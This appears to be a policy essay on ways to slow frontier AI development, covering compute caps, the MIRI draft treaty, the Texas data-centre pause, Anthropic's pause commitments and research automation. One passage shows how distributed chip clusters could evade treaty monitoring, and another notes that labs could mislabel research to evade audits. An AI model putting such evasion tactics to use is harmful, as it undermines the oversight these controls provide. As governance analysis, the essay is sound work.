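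People at Chinese labs have described the shortage as a serious handicap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to next-generation research. Scarce compute therefore seems to have hurt Alibaba's researchers, while Anthropic passed its shortage on mainly to customers.

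The best-documented delay also involves DeepSeek. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had postponed its next major model after repeated technical failures in training it on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for serving users. The export controls were only part of the cause. Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips, and preparing the training data had also taken longer than expected.

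How many months the controls have set Chinese labs back is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same labs without them. The controls also haven't cut off supply completely, because companies stockpiled chips before the rules took effect, bought weaker versions legally and rented capacity abroad, and smugglers brought in other chips. Differences in funding make the effect harder still to isolate. In 2024 OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on R&D compute as either MiniMax or Z.ai spent in a comparable year, but start-ups of that size could not have afforded to match OpenAI even if Nvidia had been allowed to sell them any chip.

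Despite that difference, Epoch AI estimates that the best freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by only about four months. Denain and Wu suggest one reason why a lab behind the frontier might need less compute. It can read papers, hear rumours and study released models, so it can skip many of the experiments that the leader had to run. It can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. MiniMax used a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs than OpenAI, as one would expect if it had skipped some experiments, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

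If copying does explain much of the Chinese labs' progress, the same shortage would slow the leading American labs more than it slowed the Chinese ones. DeepSeek could partly make up for missing chips by learning from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A limit that covered every frontier lab would leave none of them with a stronger model to learn from, so they would have to run the expensive experiments themselves.

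## Could compute be limited on purpose to slow the labs?

Limiting every frontier lab at once would require a way to check that the labs obeyed. Compute is much easier to check than research staff. A frontier lab needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few factories and use so much electricity that a large data centre is hard to hide. An inspector who knows how many chips a lab has, how fast they are and how long they ran can work out the largest model the lab could have trained. Nobody can make a similar calculation for people. As the dispute over Leo Gao's pledge shows, researchers can't always tell whether their own work counts as capability research.

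### Who could set a limit

| Who acts | What they limit | How they check |
|---|---|---|
| Labs together | The share of compute for capability research, or how able a model may be | Outside auditors examine each lab's records |
| One national government | Training of models that lack adequate safeguards | Tests, audits and the power to stop a training run |
| Many governments | The size of training runs everywhere, and some research | Inspectors in data centres, chip tracking and intelligence agencies |
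| A state or local government | New data centres | Building permits and grid connections |

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a detailed plan for the labs themselves. They propose that each company log every job on its chips, separate capability research from everything else, and publish each category's share of compute after an independent auditor has checked the figures. They count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. In their example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. Capping capability research would move most of its compute to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% of total compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They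 think a year is probably too short and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable.

With a labour weight of 0.25 and an elasticity of 1, the formula for research output implies that a lab would keep about a third of its former output if a cap cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 15%. But the cap limits only the share, so the amount of compute used for capability research can still grow. If the lab's total compute tripled every year, 15% of next year's compute would equal 45% of this year's. The year after that, the lab could use more compute for capability research than it did before the cap.

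Labs would also be tempted to mislabel their research. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method could not verify a slowdown if companies tried to evade it. They argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a lab that reported 15% could actually be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap allows.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes common limits on the models instead, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Labs would not cross these limits until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He did not name a first limit or a date. An advantage is that, unlike a cap on compute, these limits don't loosen as algorithms improve. However,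 reinforcement learning can make a model much better at practical tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so the limits would need other measurements as well. Labs that agreed to limit either compute or models without a government order might also break antitrust law.

Amodei wants legislation. The principles he published on November 30 would let regulators stop a company from training a model, or using it internally, if the safeguards did not match the model's abilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would also have to assess the risks before each new frontier training run. This would work like a licence, and how much it slowed companies would depend on how strict the regulator was. A regulator can know a run's planned compute in advance but can only predict the finished model's abilities.

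An American law would not bind Chinese labs, but it could still slow them somewhat. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

### The MIRI draft treaty

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an agreement that would cover the whole world. It has a predecessor in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition and could last for decades. It sets two thresholds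 for the total number of operations in a training run:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and inspectors monitor them.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

These limits are so low that labs could not repeat training runs they have already completed, such as those for DeepSeek's R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). People could keep using existing models. The researchers chose low numbers because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. The annotated draft (2025) describes many of its numbers as guesses.

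To verify the limits, governments would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. They also consider it insufficient to track only new chips, since a secret project could use old ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. The coalition would also develop tamper-resistant on-chip devices to do some of this checking.

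The 16-chip limit matches the upper threshold quite well. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that labs have commonly used for training. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10^22. Someone could therefore secretly carry out a run that the agreement requires inspectors to monitor.

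The draft also bans research that would make frontier AI more capable or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had continued the banned research. The treaty therefore depends partly on monitoring people, which limiting compute was supposed to avoid.

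Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign such an agreement. They also accept that inspections could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead. They believe a broad agreement is necessary because an American pause alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pact between the United States and China might gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

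### How better algorithms erode a cap

The MIRI researchers want to restrict research because labs keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. They cite a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Economists and forecasters multiply this gain in algorithmic efficiency by the growth in compute to get growth in *effective compute*.

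Suppose training compute grows fivefold each year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold. If a government freezes compute, efficiency still triples every year. Capabilities have tended to rise by similar steps each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor, so the two rates should be compared on a logarithmic scale:

`log 3 / log 15 = 0.41`

Progress continues at 41% of its former pace, so a year's progress takes about two and a half years. The table repeats the calculation for faster gains in efficiency. The last column shows how long a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would delay a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

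| Yearly gain in efficiency | Pace after compute freezes | Time for a year's progress | Until the 10^26 model fits under the 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 41% | 30 months | 4.2 years |
| 3.5 times | 44% | 27 months | 3.7 years |
| 6 times | 53% | 23 months | 2.6 years |

The middle figure comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The sixfold rate is well above both historical estimates and represents a case in which AI systems speed up the research. Averages can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could weaken a cap with little warning.

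On the other hand, researchers need compute to test ideas for making models more efficient, so a freeze should slow their work too. Whitfill and colleagues express this with an equation:

`dA/dt = k · A^(1−b) · E^m`

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute available for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find, and m measures how much additional experiments help. As long as E grows at a steady rate, so does efficiency. If E stops growing, the gains continue but shrink as the easy ideas run out.

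This example uses the same fivefold and threefold growth rates and assumes that doubling experimental compute doubles the rate of discovery (m = 1). If a government then freezes all research compute, efficiency rises 1.9-fold in the first year and 3.3-fold over three years, instead of 27-fold. The pace falls to 24% of its former level in the first year and averages 15% over the three years. With a smaller m, it would fall less.

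This is probably too pessimistic about what researchers can do without more chips. The main version of the model treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so it rules out a rapid acceleration driven by AI researchers. In an extension that includes human labour, efficiency keeps improving as long as the workforce grows.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same methods but different amounts of compute. Models trained with more compute could complete longer software tasks. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though the increase levelled off slightly at the top of the range. The result supports the assumed link between training compute and capability, but it does not show whether efficiency research would slow down without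 more experiments.

They also applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. The predicted date at which AI agents succeed at month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. The dates rest on data that end in 2025, so the length of the delays is more informative.

How much a compute cap slows progress depends on whether it covers experiments. Final training runs took up less than a quarter of R&D compute at the three labs that Denain and Wu studied. If a government capped only the size of those runs, labs could use their additional chips for smaller experiments, and efficiency might improve faster than before. A cap on all research compute would be much harder to get around.

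### The Texas pause

A government can also refuse to let companies build or power new data centres. On August 3, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the state's power grid and allowed no new connections until it was finished. His aims were affordable electricity, a reliable grid and enough water, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Slowing AI was not among them. Large users had asked for more than 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record peak demand was 91 gigawatts, as Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*.

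Governor Abbott's order pausing grid connections for Texas data centres had gaps from the start. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that it might not apply in about 50 counties outside the main grid, or to sites that generate all their own power. Lawyers advised developers in a hurry to consider starting without a grid connection, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data centres. Campaigners found that some construction permits were still being approved, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a republished Texas Tribune story.

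The environmental agency resumed its normal reviews in November. It soon gave SpaceX an air pollution permit for a planned $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid operator had not finished the grid audit by December 3 but planned to complete it by December 10. Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and promised a moratorium on data centres until the legislature passes stricter rules.

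The pause has probably not slowed any frontier lab. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an analysis that found about 25 gigawatts of data centres already under construction in Texas, three times the eventual size of OpenAI's planned site in Ohio. Another 4.6 gigawatts have permits, and 90 gigawatts are at earlier stages. Zeitlin quotes an investor who expects Hinojosa's moratorium to affect only new permits. If he is right, it would mostly reduce the compute available several years from now, because large sites take years to build. That is too late for the slowdown Amodei wants, but a lasting nationwide moratorium could eventually limit compute severely.

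The audit also tested how much a government can learn about data centres. It included more than 250 questions, and 95% of projects answered, which suggests that developers will disclose a lot when they need something from the state. They were less willing to make their answers public. By December 3, only six of more than 400 projects had indicated they might let the grid operator publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Officials thought many were reluctant to reveal their exact locations, which a treaty inspector would want to know first.

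### Would a pause only store up a jump?

Some people object that a temporary cap would create an *overhang*, because labs would keep buying chips during the cap and then use all of them at once when it ended.

Suppose a cap holds training runs at their present size for two years, while labs' chip supplies still grow fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency still triples each year. By the end, better algorithms have given the best models a ninefold gain in effective compute. When the cap lifts, a lab with 25 times as many chips can use 25 times as much compute in a training run, which brings the total gain to 225-fold. That 25-fold jump equals about 14 months of progress at the old rate.

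This jump only takes the lab to where it would have been without the cap. Suppose a dangerous capability requires 15 times today's effective compute, which labs would reach in one year without a cap. The cap would delay them until after the two years ended, giving safety researchers and governments at least an extra year.

The objection is still serious, because the first large model trained after the cap was lifted would go far beyond the dangerous level before anyone had a chance to study a model just below it. Regulators could avoid this by raising the cap in stages, perhaps fivefold at a time, and requiring safety tests after each increase. But they would have to resist pressure from companies with billions of dollars' worth of chips ready to use.

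The jump would also be smaller if labs bought fewer chips during the cap, which they might do because some of their demand comes from training. However, Anthropic has already committed to minimum payments, and customers would use the chips that researchers couldn't. Larsen and Dean's plan moves chips to customers, so a lab could quickly move them back to research once the plan ended. A limit on chip production or new data centres leaves a much smaller stockpile.

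Scher and colleagues worry that a country could leave the treaty and use its existing chips to build superintelligence before others could intervene. If governments dismantled the chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft treaty instead lets chips remain in use so that people can keep the benefits of current AI, and relies on inspections and enforcement to prevent such a breakout.

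### Costs for everyone else

A limit on new data centres would favour companies that already have compute. Their existing sites would become more valuable, and a start-up could not build its own. Companies that rent out chips, as SpaceX does, could charge even more.

Universities and independent safety researchers would struggle to pay such prices. If the size of training runs were capped instead, labs would have fewer uses for their chips and might rent some out. The MIRI draft would allow groups of up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities, enough for many academic projects. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of a lab's compute that goes to research unrelated to capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. Those chips would be inside the labs, though, so independent researchers would benefit only if the labs gave them access.

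Companies could also build elsewhere. A developer who can't get power in Texas can look in another state, or abroad if the whole country stops issuing permits. A lab that built abroad might get its compute later or at a higher price, and American inspectors would lose access to it. A government could reduce this problem by regulating its companies' training runs wherever they take place. The MIRI draft would try to bring in nearly every country and withhold chips from the rest, as American export controls already try to withhold them from China.

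### Where counting chips stops working

Counting chips works best when a lab trains its model in one large building, because a run divided among many sites is harder to detect. Fifteen hidden groups of 16 H100s, each within the MIRI draft's limit, could carry out 10^24 operations in roughly 100 days at half their maximum speed. In practice they would take longer, because chips at different sites exchange data more slowly than chips in the same building. The chips would cost about $7.5 million in total, which a company or a government could easily afford. Reaching 10^26 operations in the same time would require about 1,400 such groups, so a low ceiling is easier to evade secretly than a high one.

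Reinforcement learning creates a different problem because much of its compute goes into running a model while it attempts tasks, which can look the same from outside as serving customers. An inspector who knows that a chip is running an existing model still needs to find out whether the lab will use the answers for training. Larsen and Dean would have auditors keep a separate record of model use that produces training data, including customer conversations later used for training. The auditors would have to understand the company's software and trust its logs, which is much harder than counting chips.

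A limit on training would not stop labs from making an existing model more capable by giving it more compute for each task. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend, which began with OpenAI's o-series of models, could weaken their agreement. If a lab already had a model that could automate much of AI research, it could run thousands of copies to look for better algorithms without starting a large training run. Governments would then have to control how labs use their existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

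## What would cut a slowdown short?

A limit doesn't stop a lab that never accepted it, even if inspectors can catch labs that break it. Researchers' refusals to work and hiring restraints have the same weakness, because rivals outside them keep working and may overtake the labs that slow down. AI systems are also doing more of the research, so labs may come to depend less on researchers who threaten to stop.

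### Pausing for a year with a rival four months behind

Suppose the leading lab is six months from a dangerous capability and its nearest rival is ten months away. The leader stops all capability research for 12 months. If the rival keeps its pace, it passes the leader after four months and reaches the capability in month 10. The capability arrives four months later than it would have without the pause, and the other eight months of the pause delay only the leader.

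This assumes the rival would work just as fast without the leader. But followers study the leader's models and papers, train their own models on its models' answers, and hire its staff. Once the rival passes the point where the leader stopped, it has nobody ahead to copy. If its pace then falls to three-quarters, the last six months of progress take eight months, and it reaches the capability in month 12. The frontier is delayed by six months instead of four.

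`delay = g + d × (1/p − 1)`

Here g is the rival's distance behind the leader in months, d is the leader's distance from the capability when the leader stops, and p is the rival's pace without a leader, as a fraction of its old pace. The delay cannot exceed the length of the pause. The table uses a g of four months.

| Rival's pace with nobody to copy | Delay if the leader was 2 months from the capability | Delay if it was 6 months from it |
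|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | 4 months |
| 75% | 4.7 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 10 months |

A leader that stops early therefore gains more than one that stops at the last moment, provided that its rivals really depend on it.

Nobody has measured p, but Anthropic acts as if rivals could learn a lot from its research. In autumn 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up that research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the causes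 of the speed-up could give others a roadmap. He also called the information commercially sensitive, so safety was not the only reason for the secrecy.

A pause could also make the rival faster. Customers who want the best model may switch to the rival, and researchers who dislike waiting may apply for jobs there. If the rival in the example worked a quarter faster from the start, it would reach the capability in month 8, and a year's pause would delay the frontier by only two months.

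Something similar can happen within a single lab. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, while compute for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Total use therefore dropped by only around 2%. A lab that limits work on its most capable model can thus keep its chips and researchers busy with other models, and some of what the researchers learn may help with the restricted model later.

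### How far behind are the others?

How long a pause stays useful depends on the gap between the labs that join it and the nearest lab that doesn't. Estimates of that gap use very different measures.

| Who trails the leader | Estimated gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Other leading American labs | Often a few months | Amodei's rough estimate |
| xAI, Google and OpenAI | 8 to 22 points (March 2026) | Arena ratings |
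| Chinese labs | 6 to 12 months behind American models | Amodei's rough estimate |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek | 54 and 79 points (March 2026) | Arena ratings |
| Best open-weight model | About 4 months | Epoch AI's estimate of the lag behind closed models |
| Best open-weight model | 3.3% (March 2026) | Stanford HAI's comparison with the best closed model |

Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run. The Arena ratings come from Stanford HAI (2026), a Stanford University institute that publishes a yearly review of AI. People compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, which produces ratings like those of chess players. Anthropic led with 1,503 points. By the usual chess formula, a 22-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer 53% of the time, and a 79-point lead means they prefer it 61% of the time.

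These differences look tiny, but a lab cannot use them to work out how long it could safely pause. Voters judge answers to their own questions, and a model whose answers they prefer may still be poor at AI research. xAI came second in these ratings, although few people would have said it was closest to automating research. The ratings also date from March, and the labs have released several new flagship models since. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic were level on one index of general capability.

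All the measured gaps also leave out unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models, whose training had finished between July and October. OpenAI was training a more powerful successor to Astra at about the same time. A lab can only guess at its rivals' unreleased models, so it may believe it has a lead when it has none.

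Faster research would also change the gap between labs. If every lab doubled its speed at once, a rival four months behind a paused leader could catch up in two, so the pause would delay the frontier half as long. If only the leader sped up, its lead would grow. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about 1.9 times as fast as it did before October 2025. At that rate, each year it would gain nearly 11 months of progress, measured at the old pace, on a rival that had not sped up. But METR studied only Anthropic, and OpenAI also reports that its agents are making research faster.

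### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company used to promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now ties its commitments to what competitors do.

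Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains one firm commitment to pause when the company is ahead. It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had "a significant lead". In the earlier example, a leader following this rule would restart before month 4. It would skip the eight months of waiting that did not delay the frontier, but would also lose any chance that the rival would slow down once it had nobody to copy.

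Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The catch-up example supports the claim about pace. The claim about safety research is weaker, because a lab can stop training larger models and continue to study the ones it has.

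The policy's threshold for automated research is meant to match the term "highly capable", and a lab can cross it in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or their overall capabilities could improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. In a filing the next day, the company said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

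Some outsiders thought Anthropic was late to recognize that its models had crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the autumn assessment that Anthropic had probably crossed the line for dramatic acceleration.

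Anthropic's commitment to pause probably doesn't bind it, because the commitment applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. OpenAI has publicly set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress. If every lab adopted Anthropic's rule while several were roughly level, none would have to stop.

Anthropic has made another commitment for the opposite situation. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own models until it matches or exceeds their protection. This resembles the conditional pledge for researchers, and a single careless competitor would stop it from taking effect. An April revision (Anthropic, 2026) made explicit that the company can still pause when neither commitment applies. Such a pause would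 depend on its managers' judgement, as did the six-week postponement it announced in November.

### How much research the models now do

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part in it on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

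By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Leading, or AL4, means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL4 or the level below it, AL3, in which Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, or five to six per employee.

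In the same month, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", which it had promised for September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

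Some of the best evidence that people are still necessary comes from OpenAI's own data. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more compute, so the increase cannot be due to agents alone.

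Both companies were measuring themselves, and each has reasons to impress investors. Anthropic used Claude to rate Claude, and OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded, leaving out cases where the result was uncertain. METR's autumn study is the closest to an independent check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though that share is very uncertain. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace, so AI made progress roughly 1.6 times as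 fast.

METR does not think that AI alone can yet make the most important contributions to training a model. It also cautions that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. It saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months but has little confidence in this. Some errors could instead make progress look slower than it is. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

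Researchers' own estimates are much larger. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four, according to gentic.news. By October, staff with access to the best internal model put the figure at around 12. METR treats these casual polls as very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey that revealed little about risk. In METR's own survey, its staff reported the smallest gains of any group, which METR (2026) thinks may be because they know how often people overestimate what AI does for them.

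Kwa, a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). He bases this on Anthropic's contributors, who merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. His calculation assumes that each line is worth as much as before, but agents may well write longer code than people do. Others at METR disagree with him.

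A large gain for each researcher can mean a smaller one for the lab. In the formula for research output, with a labour weight of 0.25 and an elasticity of 1, twelve times as much labour produces only 1.9 times as much research if compute stays the same. This probably matches METR's figure by luck, since the polls are so weak. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could raise output by more than a third. If METR is right that AI has already raised Anthropic's pace by more than a third, either compute limits research less than the more pessimistic estimates suggest, or labour matters more than its share of spending implies.

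### What a walkout would still achieve

In the earlier example of a six-month stoppage, losing half the researchers at every frontier lab delayed development by 29 days (with an elasticity of 1). This figure assumes that agents do nothing without a researcher to direct them. The delay is very different if agents can carry on alone, or if the whole lab is waiting for human decisions.

| What agents can do | Effect of losing half the researchers | Delay after six months |
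|---|---|---|
| Agents stop when the people directing them leave | Research labour falls by half | 29 days |
| Agents do three-quarters of the labour and continue alone | Research labour falls by an eighth | 6 days |
| Agents do everything except judgement, which limits all other work | Research output falls by half | About 3 months |

The last row is an extreme case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If someone spends half her time writing code and an agent makes that part instant, her work goes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. This problem has already appeared at Anthropic, where Claude writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI similarly expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

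If judgement about which experiments deserve compute remains scarce, the few people who have it will gain bargaining power, because each of them keeps many AI agents usefully busy. Their refusal or resignation would hurt a lab more than it does today, and rivals would pay more to recruit them. A no-hire agreement would therefore also have a larger effect on the pace of development. Junior researchers would have little bargaining power, because agents can do their tasks. The organisers of a conditional pledge might do better to seek fewer signatures, from people with this scarce judgement.

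If agents can also supply the judgement, every way of slowing development that depends on staff becomes weaker. Even before then, a lab that expected to replace its researchers within a year could make concessions to end a walkout and withdraw them later, so staff would be better off asking for things that are hard to reverse, such as legal rights for outside evaluators. A walkout would also remove people who supervise the agents. Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review but sends only about 50 to a person. A small remaining staff could keep reviewing those, but there would be fewer people to act on what they found.

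Compute would matter more if AI systems replaced researchers, because those systems run on chips. Anthropic expects compute to determine the pace of progress if AI systems build their successors unaided, according to gentic.news. With compute's present weight of 0.75, halving it reduces research output by about 41%. If compute also supplied all the labour, halving it would reduce output by 50%.

The effect of hiring restraints is harder to predict in this case. A researcher who changed employers would contribute less labour, but one who knew which method had worked elsewhere could set thousands of agents to reproduce it. A single hire might then help a rival catch up faster than it does now.

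### Telling the two cases apart

Anthropic has tested whether its models can choose the next step in a research session. In November 2025, its best model chose better than the human researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 a newer model did so 64% of the time, according to gentic.news. This suggests that research judgement may not always depend on humans. But choosing the next step is easier to test than choosing a project that may take months to succeed or fail. In a better test, researchers and models would each choose projects in advance, and the lab would run them all and compare the results.

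OpenAI could keep publishing how often people intervene in agents' long tasks. If interventions became much less frequent in tasks lasting several days, agents would be replacing researchers. If they stayed frequent while agents did more and more of the routine work, the remaining researchers would be getting harder to replace. Anthropic's index would be more informative if the company separately reported decisions about what to work on, because an average of 26% could consist mostly of routine jobs.

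Anthropic's staff transfers to safety and security allow a more direct test. An outsider with METR's access could compare the capability projects that lost people with similar ones that did not. If the projects that lost people kept their pace, agents were filling the gaps. The comparison would need care, because managers may have taken people from projects that could spare them, and the postponed pretraining run will slow some work regardless of staffing.

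Hiring will also help indicate whether agents can replace researchers. Labs still recruit researchers quickly and pay them enormous sums, which would make little sense if agents could already do their work. If a lab stopped hiring researchers and its models kept improving at the same rate, the staff's bargaining power would already be shrinking. If labs cut junior posts while raising pay for a small senior group, that would suggest that judgement was still the bottleneck.
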